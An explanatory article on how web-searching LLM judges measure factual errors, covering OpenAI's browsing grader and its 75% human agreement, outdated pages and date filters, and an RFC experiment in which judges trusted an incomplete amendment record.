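Reading full pages accounts for only part of the lead over SAFE. Fan and colleagues looked at the claims whose content their judge assessed correctly and SAFE assessed incorrectly. In half of them, SAFE lacked context. One claim cited a review article on leptoquarks, a type of hypothetical particle, to say that they can contribute to a rare particle decay. SAFE rejected the claim because its snippets described the article only in general terms, while HalluHard's judge found the relevant discussion in the full text. In the other half of the claims, the judges differed in how strictly they read a claim's wording.

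In a second check, one annotator reviewed 100 of the judge's verdicts on legal claims and agreed with 94% of them on references and 86% on content. Seeing the judge's verdicts may have made the annotator more likely to agree.

Two of the disagreements show that a judge with access to full text can still make both kinds of error. In one, the judge found a copy of a real court decision, *Chapa v. U.S. Department of Justice*, but rejected the reference because it could not confirm the volume and page numbers. In the other, it accepted a claim that a trademark ruling on the name "Fish-Fri" supported a general rule about puns, but the annotator found no such rule in the ruling.

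### Support and truth

These judges measure whether a source supports a claim, not whether the claim is true. Fan and colleagues define hallucination purely as a lack of grounding and treat outdated training data as a separate problem. Under their rules, a model passes if it accurately reports a mistaken paper and fails if it makes a true statement with the wrong citation.

*How Grounded is Wikipedia?* (2025) makes the distinction explicit in its instructions to annotators. A set of sentences S supports a claim if, "supposing the contents of S were true", S gives more reason to believe the claim. By this definition, the old article on PayPal's website supports the claim that Alex Chriss is the chief executive, even though the claim was false by August 2026.

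FActScore also measures support from a chosen source:

FActScore = claims supported by the source / all claims in the answer

Min and colleagues argue that a statement's truthfulness should depend on a source that users consider reliable. They also assume that the source doesn't contradict itself, which they consider reasonable for Wikipedia biographies. But their data include an exception in Wikipedia's coverage of the film producer Sajid Nadiadwala. A table correctly listed one debut-director award for the film *Kick*, while the text credited the film with several and cited a news article that didn't support this. A judge that saw only the text would have accepted the false version.

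A lack of support doesn't show that a claim is false. *Evidence Absence Is Not Evidence Insufficiency* (2026) points out that the available evidence can be too weak to settle whether a claim is true or false. BAFE still counts every claim that fails both of its checks as an error.

Some checkers use a separate label for such cases. The prompt in *LLMpedia* (2026) allows a verdict of "refuted" only when the evidence explicitly contradicts the claim, and requires "insufficient" when the evidence doesn't address it. Without this rule, according to the paper, a judge treats missing evidence as contradiction and labels too many claims false.

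Separating missing evidence from conflicting evidence also helps, because a conflict may mean that one of the pages is false or outdated. A prompt in *ElementCheck* (2026) puts both under "not enough evidence". FaStfact gives them separate labels, but its final score counts both as unsupported. A low score could therefore mean that a model made things up, that its sources disagreed, or that the search found too little about the subject.

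## OpenAI's browsing grader: what 75% agreement leaves unknown

AI companies also use LLM judges with web search to measure how often their own models get facts wrong. OpenAI's *GPT-5 System Card*, the safety report published with GPT-5 in August 2025, describes two such graders and reports how often people agreed with one of them.

### Two graders

The first grader is an unnamed language model with web access. OpenAI ran its models with browsing enabled on prompts representative of real ChatGPT conversations. The grader extracted the factual claims from each response and marked major and minor errors.

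The table shows OpenAI's published results. The model gpt-5-thinking reasons before it answers and replaced o3, while gpt-5-main is faster and replaced GPT-4o.

| Model | Incorrect claims | Responses with a major error | Correct claims per response |
|---|---|---|---|
| gpt-5-thinking | 4.5% | 4.8% | 7.2 |
| o3 | 12.7% | 22.0% | 7.7 |
| gpt-5-main | 9.6% | 11.6% | 5.9 |
| GPT-4o | 12.9% | 20.6% | 6.8 |

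The newer models' lower error rates did not come just from making fewer claims. These figures work out to about 7.5 claims per response for gpt-5-thinking, of which 0.3 were wrong, and 8.8 for o3, of which 1.1 were wrong.

The second grader is o3 with a browser. OpenAI used it on prompts from two public collections, FActScore, which asks for biographies, and LongFact, which asks for detailed answers about particular things or broad concepts. One instance of o3 lists the claims in a response. Other instances each take ten claims, search the web and mark each claim true, false or unsure. By this measure, gpt-5-thinking made less than a fifth as many factual errors as o3, whether or not the models under test could browse.

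The gap was much smaller on SimpleQA, which has fixed answers. Without web access, gpt-5-thinking answered 40% of the questions wrongly and o3 46%. They answered 55% and 54% correctly, so most of the improvement came from gpt-5-thinking declining to answer more often. The smaller gap doesn't show that the browsing grader was wrong, because SimpleQA asks for one particular fact, whereas a model writing a biography can leave out anything it is unsure of.

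### The grading prompts

OpenAI published the prompts for the o3 grader, but not those for the grader it used on ChatGPT conversations. The fact-checking prompt limits o3 to three searches per claim and instructs it to give the URL, an excerpt and a summary of each page it relies on. If the claim is ambiguous or the evidence is inconclusive, o3 should answer "unsure". If the evidence contradicts the extracted claim but not the original response, o3 should not count an error, so that the tested model isn't penalized for extraction mistakes.

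The prompt contains no instructions on source quality, dates or conflicting pages. A conflict might count as inconclusive evidence, but o3 has to judge whether a company's website outweighs a forum post, or whether two similar articles are independent. It may do this well without instructions, but OpenAI reports no validation of this grader.

The claim-listing prompt requires self-contained sentences but not the date of the response, so o3 could extract the earlier claim about PayPal's chief executive without the date on which it had to be true.

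OpenAI also doesn't explain how it counts "unsure" claims. Suppose o3 marks 90 claims true, 4 false and 6 unsure. The error rate is 4% if the unsure claims count as correct, 4.3% if OpenAI leaves them out and 10% if they count as errors.

### How to read the 75%

To validate the first grader, OpenAI had people independently assess claims the grader had extracted. The people agreed with the grader on 75% of the claims. OpenAI then inspected the disagreements and found that the grader tended to catch more real errors than the people did, which gave OpenAI confidence in the grader.

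This is a reasonable reply, because people miss errors too. Suppose the grader and the people were both right in the 75% of cases where they agreed, and that the grader was right in a share q of the disagreements and the people in the rest. The grader's accuracy would then be 0.75 + 0.25q. If q were 0.8, the grader would be 95% accurate and the people 80%.

However, OpenAI did not publish the number of claims, the qualifications of the people who checked them, or q. It also didn't say whether the inspectors knew which verdict was the grader's. An inspector who sees a detailed explanation with links beside a human verdict with no explanation may side with the grader too often. As in the SAGE error analysis, inspecting only disagreements misses mistakes that the grader and the humans both made. It also misses false statements that the grader never extracted.

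The meaning of 75% agreement also depends on what share of claims the people and the grader each passed. If each passed 85%, they would agree on 74.5% of claims by chance, and Cohen's kappa would be only 0.02. If each passed half, kappa would be 0.5.

The sample probably wasn't typical of the claims in the table, where the grader rejected at most 12.9% of any model's claims. If the sample had been similar and the verdicts were simply pass or fail, the grader's rejections could explain at most 12.9 of the 25 points of disagreement. The other 12.1 points or more would have to be claims that the grader passed and people rejected, which is hard to reconcile with the grader catching more errors. OpenAI may have chosen a sample with more suspected errors, or counted disputes over whether an error was major or minor. Either way, it would be a mistake to read the 25% disagreement as the grader's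 error rate on the published results.

The most important missing figure is the split between false acceptances and false rejections. The grader marked 4.5% of gpt-5-thinking's claims incorrect, so at most 4.5% of the claims were false rejections. The results set no such limit on false acceptances. If the grader missed half of the errors and never rejected a true claim, the real error rate would be 9%.

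OpenAI also did not publish how many of the grader's mistakes came from false or outdated pages and how many came from misreading good ones. Without this breakdown, outsiders can't tell whether better sources would improve the grader.

### Why low error rates are harder to measure

As models improve, they make fewer real errors for a grader to find and more true claims for it to reject by mistake. Suppose a grader misses 30% of false claims and wrongly rejects 1% of true ones. Applying the earlier score formula to errors gives these results:

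| True error rate | Reported error rate | Share of reported errors that are false rejections |
|---|---|---|
| 12% | 9.3% | 9% |
| 4% | 3.8% | 26% |
| 1% | 1.7% | 59% |
| 0.5% | 1.3% | 74% |

When the true error rate falls from 1% to 0.5%, the reported rate falls by only about 20%, because the grader also rejects some true claims. A grader that missed 30% of every model's errors but never rejected a true claim would understate all the rates, but a model that made half as many errors as another would still have half the reported rate.

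OpenAI acknowledged a related problem in its July 2026 card for GPT-5.6 with a different judge, which looked for misbehaviour in simulated ChatGPT conversations. This judge was known to have lower precision on fabricated facts, meaning that more of its flags were wrong. OpenAI cited this and the very low overall rate of fabrication as reasons not to consider the increases in fabrication it had found particularly high-risk.

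A large gap between two models can reflect a real difference in accuracy even if the grader makes a fair number of mistakes. Suppose that gpt-5-thinking and o3 were equally accurate and that the grader made no false rejections. To report error rates of 4.5% and 12.7% respectively, the grader would have to miss at least 65% of gpt-5-thinking's errors, even if it caught all of o3's. Such a large difference in miss rates seems unlikely, so gpt-5-thinking was probably more accurate on these prompts, although the size of its lead is uncertain.

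Small differences between models' error rates are much less reliable. The news site Aigazine reports that in OpenAI's December 2025 figures, 0.8% of GPT-5.2 Thinking's claims were incorrect, compared with 1.1% for GPT-5 Thinking. That difference could arise if the grader wrongly rejected three more claims per thousand from GPT-5 Thinking.

### When both models read the same wrong page

If the model under test can browse, it may take a false claim from a page that the grader later finds and relies on. This could easily happen with the outdated PayPal article, and is more likely if both models use the same search engine. The o3 grader also receives the full response, so if the response links to its source, the grader has the misleading page's address before it starts searching.

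Shared pages can also distort comparisons. Suppose two models each get 4% of their claims wrong, and the grader never rejects a correct claim. The first model answers from memory, and the grader catches 90% of its errors, for a reported error rate of 3.6%. The second model browses, and half of its errors come from pages that the grader also relies on. The grader catches none of those and 90% of the rest, for a reported rate of 1.8%. The browsing model's reported rate is lower only because the grader misses more of its errors.

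The size of this effect is unknown. OpenAI could start to estimate it for the o3 grader by counting how often the grader relied on a page that the answer had also used, because o3 has to list the pages behind each verdict. OpenAI has not published such a count with the GPT-5 results. Human checks may also miss the problem, because a person who looks up the claim may find the same page.

The grader and the model under test can also learn the same false claims in training. This risk is clearest when o3 grades its own answers, because whatever led it to make a false claim may also lead it to accept that claim. That would hide some of o3's errors and make gpt-5-thinking's lead look too small. But the two models come from the same company and may have learned some of the same false claims, so o3 could also miss some of gpt-5-thinking's errors and make its lead look too large.

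### Later system cards

OpenAI still used a grader with web access but changed the tests. In its December 2025 card for GPT-5.2, OpenAI again used prompts representative of ChatGPT conversations and found GPT-5.2 Thinking on par with its predecessors or slightly better. In the launch announcement, OpenAI reported that responses with errors were 30% less common than with GPT-5.1 Thinking, but added that the models used to detect these errors "may make errors themselves".

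In August, 4.5% of GPT-5 Thinking's claims were incorrect, and 4.8% of its responses had a major error. By December, according to Aigazine, the same model's rate of incorrect claims had fallen to 1.1%, but its rate of responses with a major error had risen to 7.3%. An update to the model alone is unlikely to explain both changes, so OpenAI had probably changed the prompts, the way it counted claims or the grader.

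OpenAI's *GPT-5.6* (2026), an August update to the model's card, uses three deliberately difficult sets of prompts: fact-heavy conversations, conversations users had flagged for errors, and medical, legal and financial questions. The grader, which still has web access, measured roughly 60% lower error rates for GPT-5.6 Sol than for GPT-5.5 Instant on all three sets. OpenAI warns that the absolute rates do not represent ordinary use, and it does not report how often the grader agrees with people.

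The July card for GPT-5.6 and the September card for GPT-6 Astra report only on the flagged conversations. OpenAI measures whether the new model makes any factual error and whether it repeats the one the user reported. The second measure should depend less on search because the user has already identified the suspected error, though users can be mistaken. Neither card's hallucination section describes the grader or any validation of it.

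A test built from conversations that earlier models got wrong also favours newer models, because a new model that makes just as many mistakes overall, but on different questions, will score higher on it.

OpenAI kept the flagged-conversation test in two October documents, *GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna* (2026) and the *Addendum to GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), which covers GPT-6.1 Terra. It has published new cards and updates about once a month since August, most recently the *GPT-6.2 System Card* (2026) on 17 November. At that pace, even small changes to the tests make it hard to track factual accuracy from one model to the next.

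OpenAI changed Astra's published hallucination rate twice within about a day of the model's launch. Forlini (2026), in *OpenAI quietly boosts some of Astra's evaluation metrics*, compared archived copies of the launch post. The post first gave rates of 4.2% for Astra and 12.2% for GPT-5.6 Sol, then 2% and 9.4%, and then the original figures again. Astra's rate was always lower than Sol's, but it was about a third of Sol's in the original figures and about a fifth in the temporary ones. An OpenAI spokesperson said that most evaluations vary by a few percentage points with the exact version of the model, the test setup and the run.

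Anka Reuel and Mike Hardy, researchers at Stanford, told Forlini that the Astra card gives "barely any details about the evaluation", not even the number of test items. The margin of error depends on that number. For a rate of 4.2%, it would be about 1.8 points either way with 500 independent items and 0.6 points with 5,000.

Anthropic instead tested the factual accuracy of Claude Mythos Preview without giving the model web search or other tools, according to *Honesty & Hallucinations*, a guide to the model's system card. The main score on the three benchmarks is the share of correct answers minus the share of incorrect ones, so a wrong guess scores worse than admitting uncertainty. On one internal set of difficult questions, the model answered 60.1% correctly and was unsure on 12.9%, which leaves 27.0% incorrect and a net score of 33.1 points.

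A grader can usually check answers to such questions against known answers, so a bad web page is less likely to mislead it. But a test without search cannot measure how often a model picks up false claims from the web.

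## Outdated pages: when the correct answer has changed

The stored answers in a test set can also go out of date. The test portion of AVeriTeC, a fact-checking dataset, has 500 real claims, each stored with evidence and a verdict. *CAAFC* (Eldifrawi, Wang and Trabelsi, 2026) reports 57 claims for which current Google results led to a different verdict from the stored one.

The fact-checker CAAFC splits a claim into atomic claims and lists the official or original sources that could settle them. It then queries Google's AI Mode, which summarises search results, for information with dates, covering both the time of the claim and the present. A language model gives a verdict based on that summary. The researchers ran CAAFC with three models and flagged every claim for which all three gave the same verdict but AVeriTeC's label differed.

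### Evidence can be too old or too new

One flagged claim is that the US Surgeon General had previously said masks don't stop the general public from catching the coronavirus. AVeriTeC labels it true, based on evidence from 2020. CAAFC's search returned a 2021 timeline from the *Los Angeles Times*. According to Google's summary, the Surgeon General discouraged the public from buying and wearing masks in February and March 2020. Officials later reversed this advice and explained that they had wanted to save medical masks for health workers. All three models then called the claim false.

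The old label looks right in this case, although Eldifrawi and colleagues present it as one that newer evidence corrects. The claim is about what the Surgeon General had said earlier, and a later change of advice can't alter that. The timeline reports those earlier statements. The models seem to have checked instead whether the advice still stood. The stored evidence was also weak, since it was about how well masks work and didn't mention the Surgeon General.

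Another example is a claim from October 2020 that Joe and Jill Biden's income had recently increased. Google's summary reported a fall in 2020, from $985,000 to $607,336, and a 7% rise in 2023. Two of the models accepted the claim because of the 2023 rise, which can't support a claim made three years earlier. Their verdict matched AVeriTeC's label, so a benchmark would score it as correct. The third model rejected the claim, partly because of the 2020 fall, but nobody could have known the full-year figure in October.

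Newer evidence is sometimes better. AVeriTeC lists the evidence on whether ivermectin treats the coronavirus as conflicting, but trials in 2021 and 2022 found no meaningful benefit. The drug's effect did not change between 2020 and 2022, so the later trials are the best evidence on whether it ever worked. The older evidence matters only for judging what doctors could reasonably have believed in 2020.

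A judge needs to check whether a page's information was correct on the date the claim is about. The page's publication date can help with this, but it isn't conclusive.

Some of the 57 cases are search failures rather than outdated labels. For a claim about children in Mexico being kidnapped for their organs, Google returned a summary about Donald Trump's Covid-19 diagnosis. All three models called the claim unverifiable, although it was labeled "false". Three students compared the two sets of evidence for 100 flagged claims from several datasets and generally preferred Google's. But better evidence doesn't guarantee a better verdict, as the mask example shows.

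Eldifrawi and colleagues also removed the flagged claims and retested CAAFC on AVeriTeC's own evidence. Accuracy rose from 78% to 88%, but this doesn't show that the checking improved, because deleting 57 wrong verdicts would produce the same rise, from 390 correct out of 500 to 390 out of 443.

### How often an old document overturns a correct answer

In *Stale-Document Poisoning*, Ahmed, Galke Poech and Röttger (2026) measured how readily models abandon a correct answer after reading an outdated document. They collected 317 cases in which the correct answer had changed: 100 in law, 87 in medicine, 70 in the policies of online platforms and 60 in software. In 2024, for example, the US Supreme Court ended the Chevron doctrine, under which courts had deferred to federal agencies for four decades.

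The researchers first asked each question without a document. When a model answered correctly, they asked again with one outdated document in the prompt and checked whether the answer became wrong. Each document was a short statement of the old recommendation and its year, drawn from an official source.

On the medical questions, an outdated document led Llama 3.1 8B to abandon 30% of its correct answers and Qwen2.5 7B to abandon 37%. When the prompt also told the models to follow the document if it conflicted with their prior knowledge, the rates rose to 66% and 75%. With that instruction, the rates for four open-weight models ranged from 17% to 91% across the four subjects. GPT-5.5, a much stronger model, abandoned 74 of its 83 correct medical answers after reading an outdated document, but only 12 of 46 in law.

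A judge may similarly be instructed to use only the evidence provided and not its prior knowledge, as in CAAFC's prompt. This guards against errors in the judge's prior knowledge but discourages the judge from using that knowledge to reject an old page.

The models followed good documents just as readily. Given up-to-date medical documents, they corrected 97% to 100% of the answers they had got wrong. Telling judges to distrust all retrieved pages would therefore lose much of the benefit of search, including SAGE's gains on the changing facts in FreshQA.

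A second experiment tested whether models can tell when a document has expired. For 50 of the changed answers, Ahmed and colleagues showed each model the same old document twice, with the same question and answer options. The first prompt gave a date when the document was still valid, and the second gave a date after it had expired. A model that used the dates properly would choose the old answer the first time and the current answer the second.

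The table shows how often models chose the old answer while it was valid, minus how often they chose it after it had expired. A perfect model would score 1, and a model that ignored the dates would score 0.

| Model | Dates only | Expiry stated in a sentence | Expiry stated in a table |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 0.04 | 0.30 | 0.28 |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 0.06 | 0.18 | 0.42 |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 0.14 | 0.94 | 1.00 |
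| Qwen2.5 72B | 0.12 | 1.00 | 1.00 |

Document dates alone made little difference, even for the larger models. A document's date doesn't show when its advice stopped applying, so a model must already have that information or guess. The two larger models switched answers almost every time once the prompt stated when the old evidence expired.

A general warning that a document is outdated may not work as well. When asked directly, Llama 3.1 8B labelled all 87 outdated medical documents as superseded, but also 39 of the 87 current ones. When a separate prompt told it to follow the document, it still failed 35 of the 53 questions it had answered correctly without a document.

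### When the current page is in the results

Ahmed and colleagues put the old document directly into the prompt. In a real search, old and current pages usually appear together, and the model has to choose which to read. Walters and colleagues, whose PayPal example appeared earlier, tested this situation with 225 facts that changed after the models' training. These include 43 deaths, 62 new clauses in US drug labels and 13 changes from company filings, such as the appointment of a new senior officer. The rest are mostly company financial results and sports transfers.

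GPT-5.6 Luna, the only proprietary model in the study, answered from search snippets without opening a page in 53.6% of its searches when it used OpenAI's search tool. With the researchers' frozen search results, it did so in only 9.9%. The other models ranged from 2.6% for gpt-oss-120b to 76.0% for qwen3-8b. Because Luna's rate differed so much between the two setups, this habit seems to depend on the search tool as well as the model, so a judge's developers may be able to change it without replacing the model.

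The risk depends on the kind of fact. For the deaths, at least one snippet reported the death in 91% of cases, but in 53% a snippet still described the person as living. For the sports transfers, 72% of searches returned a snippet with the new club and 70% returned one with the old club. When the open-weight models answered sports questions from snippets alone, 20.2% of their answers were outdated.

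Drug labels cause a different problem. Search snippets included the new clause for only 5 of the 62 labels and never included the outdated information. A judge that reads only snippets would therefore rarely find support for a correct claim about a new warning, and might reject it.

When models gave outdated answers to questions that asked for sources, 27 of the 33 relevant citations led to a page that contradicted the answer. A judge that opened the cited page would have a good chance of catching these errors.

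Both studies tested models that answer questions, not judges. In the task closest to judging, Walters and colleagues gave models a short list of facts about a person or drug, with one outdated line among true ones. When asked whether the list was accurate, Luna missed the outdated line in 4.9% of cases and qwen3-8b missed it in 33.1%. When asked only for sources, not a verdict, gpt-oss-120b failed to flag the outdated line in 29 of 44 lists. Repeating the full prompt after each opened page corrected 41 of 157 failures, and developers of judges could test this simple change.

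Search still greatly improved Luna's accuracy on single claims, from 55.7% when it relied on memory to 97.5% with OpenAI's search tool, not counting cases where it declined to answer.

### How outdated pages can reverse a ranking

A few changed facts can lead a judge to rank the wrong model first. Suppose a benchmark has 100 questions, and the correct answers to ten of them have recently changed. Model A gives the current answer to all ten. Model B gives the old answer to all ten but does slightly better on the other 90. The judge grades the 90 stable questions perfectly but relies on outdated pages for the other ten.

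| | Model A | Model B |
|---|---|---|
| Correct answers to the 90 stable questions | 72 | 74 |
| Correct answers to the 10 changed questions | 10 | 0 |
| True score | 82 | 74 |
| Score from the judge | 72 | 84 |

Model A is eight points better, but the judge scores it twelve points worse. The judge marks 90 of each model's 100 answers correctly, so a developer who saw only its accuracy might trust the ranking.

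The judge can rank the models wrongly even if it gets only some of the ten changed questions wrong. Each error takes a point from Model A and gives one to Model B, so Model A's lead is 8 − 2k, where k is the number of errors. The models tie when k is four, and Model B leads when k is five or more.

This is an extreme case of the unequal error rates described earlier. The judge wrongly rejects 10 of Model A's 82 correct answers (12%) and none of Model B's. It wrongly accepts 10 of Model B's 26 wrong answers (38%) and none of Model A's.

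Old answer keys have a similar effect. In *When Benchmarks Age*, Jiang, Chang and colleagues (2025) checked time-sensitive questions in five popular benchmarks. By July 2025, between 24% and 64% of the stored answers to these questions were out of date. One key still named China as the most populous country, although India had overtaken it.

Some questions in the Natural Questions benchmark have answers that can change over time. On these questions, 24.1% of GPT-4o-mini's answers matched the current facts but were marked wrong because the answer key was outdated, compared with 10.3% for the older Llama 2 7B. These figures are approximate, because Jiang and colleagues found the current answers by automated search, and human reviewers judged only about 90% of a sample of the results to be accurate.

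### Limiting a search by date

Developers can try to keep out unsuitable pages by setting an end date for the search. Trinh, Nguyen and Hy (2025), in *Towards Robust Fact-Checking*, set a different end date for each of three benchmarks. For SciFact, a set of scientific claims, their fact-checker limits its Google searches to pages from 3 October 2020 or earlier. The aim is to stop it from using information that didn't exist when the benchmark's creators wrote the labels.

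An end date would have excluded the 2023 income figures in the Biden example, but it would also exclude the later ivermectin trials. It doesn't filter out pages that are too old, because a page from 2010 passes a 2020 limit.

Searches with an end date can also return later information. El Lahib, Xia and colleagues (2026) tested such searches in *Temporal Leakage in Search-Engine Date-Filtered Web Retrieval*, using about 390 forecasting questions whose outcomes were already known. They limited each search to the time before the question opened and collected about 100 pages per question. For 71% of questions on Google and 81% on DuckDuckGo, at least one page contained later information that strongly pointed to the answer. A judge that reads only three or five pages would see such a page less often, but about a third of all the pages contained some later information.

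The researchers found several ways that later information can get past a date limit on search results. A missile database first published in 2017 passed a 2021 limit, although its owners had added launches up to 2023. A 2016 article was unchanged, but a list of related stories beside it mentioned a launch in December 2023. Another page gave 2020 as the date of its last update but described Finland joining NATO in 2023. A page can also reveal the answer by what it leaves out. For example, a timeline of conflict between the US and Iran that runs to 2025 and lists no war shows that none had started by 2024.

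*Pitfalls in Evaluating Language Model Forecasters* (2025) notes that a search engine may rank old pages using newer information, so later events can also affect which old pages a judge sees. El Lahib and colleagues recommend searching a saved copy of the web from the right date. This excludes pages that are too new, but the copy still contains pages that were already outdated when it was saved.

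### Filtering pages by publication date

Another approach is to score each result by its publication date. *Agentic Multi-Persona Framework for Evidence-Aware Fake News Detection* (Bukke, Pandey et al., 2025) compares each page's date with the median date of the search results. A page with the median date scores 1, and the score falls steadily to a fixed minimum as the gap grows to a year. Pages without a date score 0. This score is one of four that decide which pages the system keeps, and the published tests don't isolate its effect.

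The method suits news stories, because most reports of an event appear at about the same time. But it could favor outdated pages when a fact has changed. Suppose a search returns four articles from June 2024 that name Chriss as PayPal's chief executive and one from March 2026 that names Enrique Lores. The median date is in June 2024, so the four outdated articles get the top score and the current one gets the minimum. A current but undated page on the company's website would score even lower.

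Favouring the newest page avoids this problem but depends on accurate dates. Ahmed and colleagues tested a ranking formula that gave equal weight to relevance and recency, with a small bonus for pages that said they replaced earlier advice. Each question had one current document and two outdated ones. With correct dates, the documents still overturned between 53% and 61% of correct answers, a reduction of 4.6 to 10.0 percentage points. Without dates, the change was small and not statistically significant. With wrong dates, the formula never chose the current document, which was worse than ranking by relevance alone.

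Publishers can also make old pages look new. Fang, Tao and colleagues (2025) point out in *Do Large Language Models Favor Recent Content?* that correcting a typo can be enough to reset a page's "last updated" date. They added invented dates to passages and asked seven models, including GPT-4o, to rank them by relevance. All seven favoured the passages with newer dates, and some passages moved as many as 95 places in a list of 100. Larger models were less affected. A judge built on such a model may favour recent pages even if its developers never asked it to.

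Recency is a poor guide to whether a page is correct, even when the dates are accurate. Old pages often remain correct. For the claim about the Surgeon General, a record of the statement from early 2020 would be the best evidence, and a filter that kept only the past year's pages would remove it. New pages can also repeat outdated information, for instance when a writer copies an executive's job title from an old profile.

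A more promising approach is to search for the event that made the old answer outdated. For the PayPal claim, the judge could search for the appointment of a new chief executive and include the date of the change with the evidence. Results from Ahmed and colleagues suggest that a capable model would use such a date well, although they did not test judges. Some organisations publish records of which documents have replaced others, and these records could supply the dates if they are complete.

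## The RFC experiment: judges that trusted an incomplete record

Records of which documents have replaced others usually have gaps. An official register can lag behind new amendments, and software that extracts replacements from documents misses some. *What Do LLM Judges Actually Verify?* (Shah, Kakade and Patel, 2026) tested what judges do when such a record lists a replaced document as current, even though the newer document is also in the prompt. The judges usually followed the record.

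### A collection with a reliable index

An RFC (Request for Comments) is a numbered document about how some part of the internet works, such as email. The Internet Engineering Task Force (IETF), which develops internet standards, publishes its technical documents as RFCs, and the series has more than 9,000 of them. According to the IETF's *About RFCs*, the text of an RFC never changes after publication, except to repair a badly rendered copy. To change a standard, engineers publish a new RFC, and an index records how it relates to the old one.

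The RFC Editor's *Tips for Reading RFCs* explains the two main relations between RFCs. A new RFC that completely replaces an old one "obsoletes" it, while one that makes substantive changes without replacing the old RFC "updates" it, so readers may need both.

The index makes a good answer key because the publisher maintains it and nobody has to interpret the documents to decide which one is current. Shah and colleagues had first tried using regulations on rooftop solar power in India, where no such index exists, so an AI system had to extract which documents replaced which. When two of the researchers checked 34 of the extracted links, they judged that 5 were not changes. Human reviewers also disagreed with the AI-built answer key in 18 of 60 cases, so the researchers base none of their main results on that study.

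In *What obsoletes what?*, a message to a mailing list about RFCs, Carpenter (2024) counted 1,330 obsoleted RFCs in the index. Shah and colleagues drew 48 replacements from the simplest cases, in which exactly one RFC had replaced the old one and was still current.

### Four answers for each replacement

The judge reviews answers to questions about which document specifies a topic on a given date. Each answer cites one RFC. In one case, RFC 6312, a guide to using the newer IPv6 internet addresses in mobile networks, came out in July 2011, and RFC 6342 replaced it a month later under the same title. The table shows the four items the researchers built for each replacement.

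| Item | Answer under review | Correct? | Kind of poor judge it exposes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fault | Cites RFC 6312 for October 2026 | No | One that passes everything |
| Successor | Cites RFC 6342 for October 2026 | Yes | One that objects to everything |
| Earlier date | Cites RFC 6312 for a date before its replacement | Yes | One that objects to any old document |
| Decoy | Cites a different RFC that a newer one has updated but not replaced | Yes | One that objects whenever a newer document on the topic exists |

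In a pilot, the earlier-date item showed that Qwen 2.5 32B was objecting to old documents without comparing dates. The model caught 42 of the 48 faults, but it also flagged 43 of the 48 answers that were correct on the earlier date. Adding two worked examples to the prompt reduced these false alarms to 5.

The judge must also give a reason for each objection, from a fixed list that includes "content error" and "unsupported". A fault counts as caught only if the judge's reason is that the cited document had been replaced. Otherwise, a judge could get credit for an irrelevant objection. In the pilot, Gemini 3.1 Pro objected to all 24 faults when given only the citation, but it gave the right reason for 11.

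Gemini, Claude Opus 4.5 and Gemma 4 26B each objected to between 19 and 22 of the 48 correct answers, which cited the successor, but never because they thought the successor was out of date. The researchers suspect the judges objected because the question gave the old document's title.

### What the judges missed

The judges saw the title, date and abstract of both documents. Shah and colleagues removed any sentence in the abstracts that announced the replacement or named the other document, so the judges had to infer that one document had replaced the other. In some versions of the test, the prompt also included a line headed "amendment record lookup", which gave the cited document's status on the date in question.

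When the record was complete, the judges caught 47 or 48 of the 48 faults. The complete record also reduced false alarms. GPT-5.5 flagged 8 of the 48 decoys when it had only the texts and none when it had the record. But a simple program that looks up each document in the record would have caught every fault with no false alarms, so a developer learns little about the judge from a test with a complete record.

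The researchers then removed 24 of the 48 replacements from the record. For these faults, the status line now read "in force", although the newer document was still in the prompt.

| Judge | Caught from the texts alone (of 24) | Caught with the damaged record (of 24) | Passed without any objection, with the damaged record |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 23 | 1 | 23 |
| GPT-5.5 | 23 | 9 | 15 |
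| Claude Opus 4.5 | 17 | 9 | 13 |
| Gemma 4 26B | 13 | 0 | 24 |

Every judge did worse with the record than without it, and none caught a fault it had missed when given only the texts. The drops were statistically significant for all four judges and recurred when Shah and colleagues removed a different random set of 24, half of which were also in the first set. Gemini fell from 22 catches to 4, GPT-5.5 from 24 to 10, Claude from 19 to 12 and Gemma from 17 to 0.

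The size of the drop is less certain, especially for comparisons between judges. In the pilot, which removed different replacements, Claude still made 10 of the 11 catches it had made from the texts.

The judges had reason to give the record some weight, since nothing in the prompt suggested that it was incomplete and it was right about the decoys. It is more worrying that they usually passed the answer without mentioning the evidence against it in the texts.

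The judges may have missed these faults partly because the list of reasons had no option for a conflict between the record and the evidence. In a follow-up, the researchers added one. Gemini chose it for 14 of the 24 faults, while the other judges chose it for three or fewer. No judge chose it for more than one correct answer, so a developer could add this option and send the flagged answers to a person, and few correct answers would be flagged by mistake. With three of these four judges, however, most of the missed faults would still get through.

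Models may also examine reassuring information less closely than alarming information. In *Trusting the Tool*, Liu and Gao (2026) asked models to check code for security flaws and gave them false notes about it. False notes that a safety check was present reduced the detection of real flaws by up to 19 percentage points. False notes that a check was missing never significantly reduced accuracy, because the models tended to look for the check and find it. A status line that reads "in force" is similarly reassuring.

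Judges sometimes reject the information they are given. *Judging Against the Reference* (Lee, Hwang and colleagues, 2026) replaced the reference answers in several question sets with wrong ones and told judges to grade by them. On science questions, GPT-4o's accuracy at following the reference fell from 98.5% to 49.8%, often because it rejected answers that matched the reference but contradicted what it had learned in training. GPT-5's accuracy fell by only 2.3 points. Together with the RFC results, this suggests that a judge may resist a misleading source on a well-known fact but follow it on an obscure one, such as the status of a technical document.

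### Rewording, labels and warnings

Shah and colleagues also tested three other versions of the damaged record. One changed "in force" to "no replacement recorded", another labelled the original line as an unverified note from an automated tagger, and the third added a warning that the record omits some replacements. The table shows how many of the same 24 faults each judge caught.

| Judge | "No replacement recorded" | Unverified note | Warning |
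|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 6 | 18 | 22 |
| GPT-5.5 | 10 | 24 | 23 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 11 | 17 | 17 |
| Gemma 4 26B | 0 | 2 | 5 |

The rewording turned a false statement into a true one, because the record did not contain a replacement. It still made little difference, so an omission was enough to mislead the judges.

The unverified label and the warning restored most of the lost catches for Gemini, GPT-5.5 and Claude, but had little effect on Gemma. Claude's improvement was not statistically significant after correction for multiple tests, though Claude had only eight catches to regain.

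The false alarms also returned with the warning. GPT-5.5 flagged 8 of the 48 decoys and Gemini flagged 6, both up from none, while Claude flagged 7, up from 4. They had flagged 8, 6 and 9, respectively, from the texts alone.

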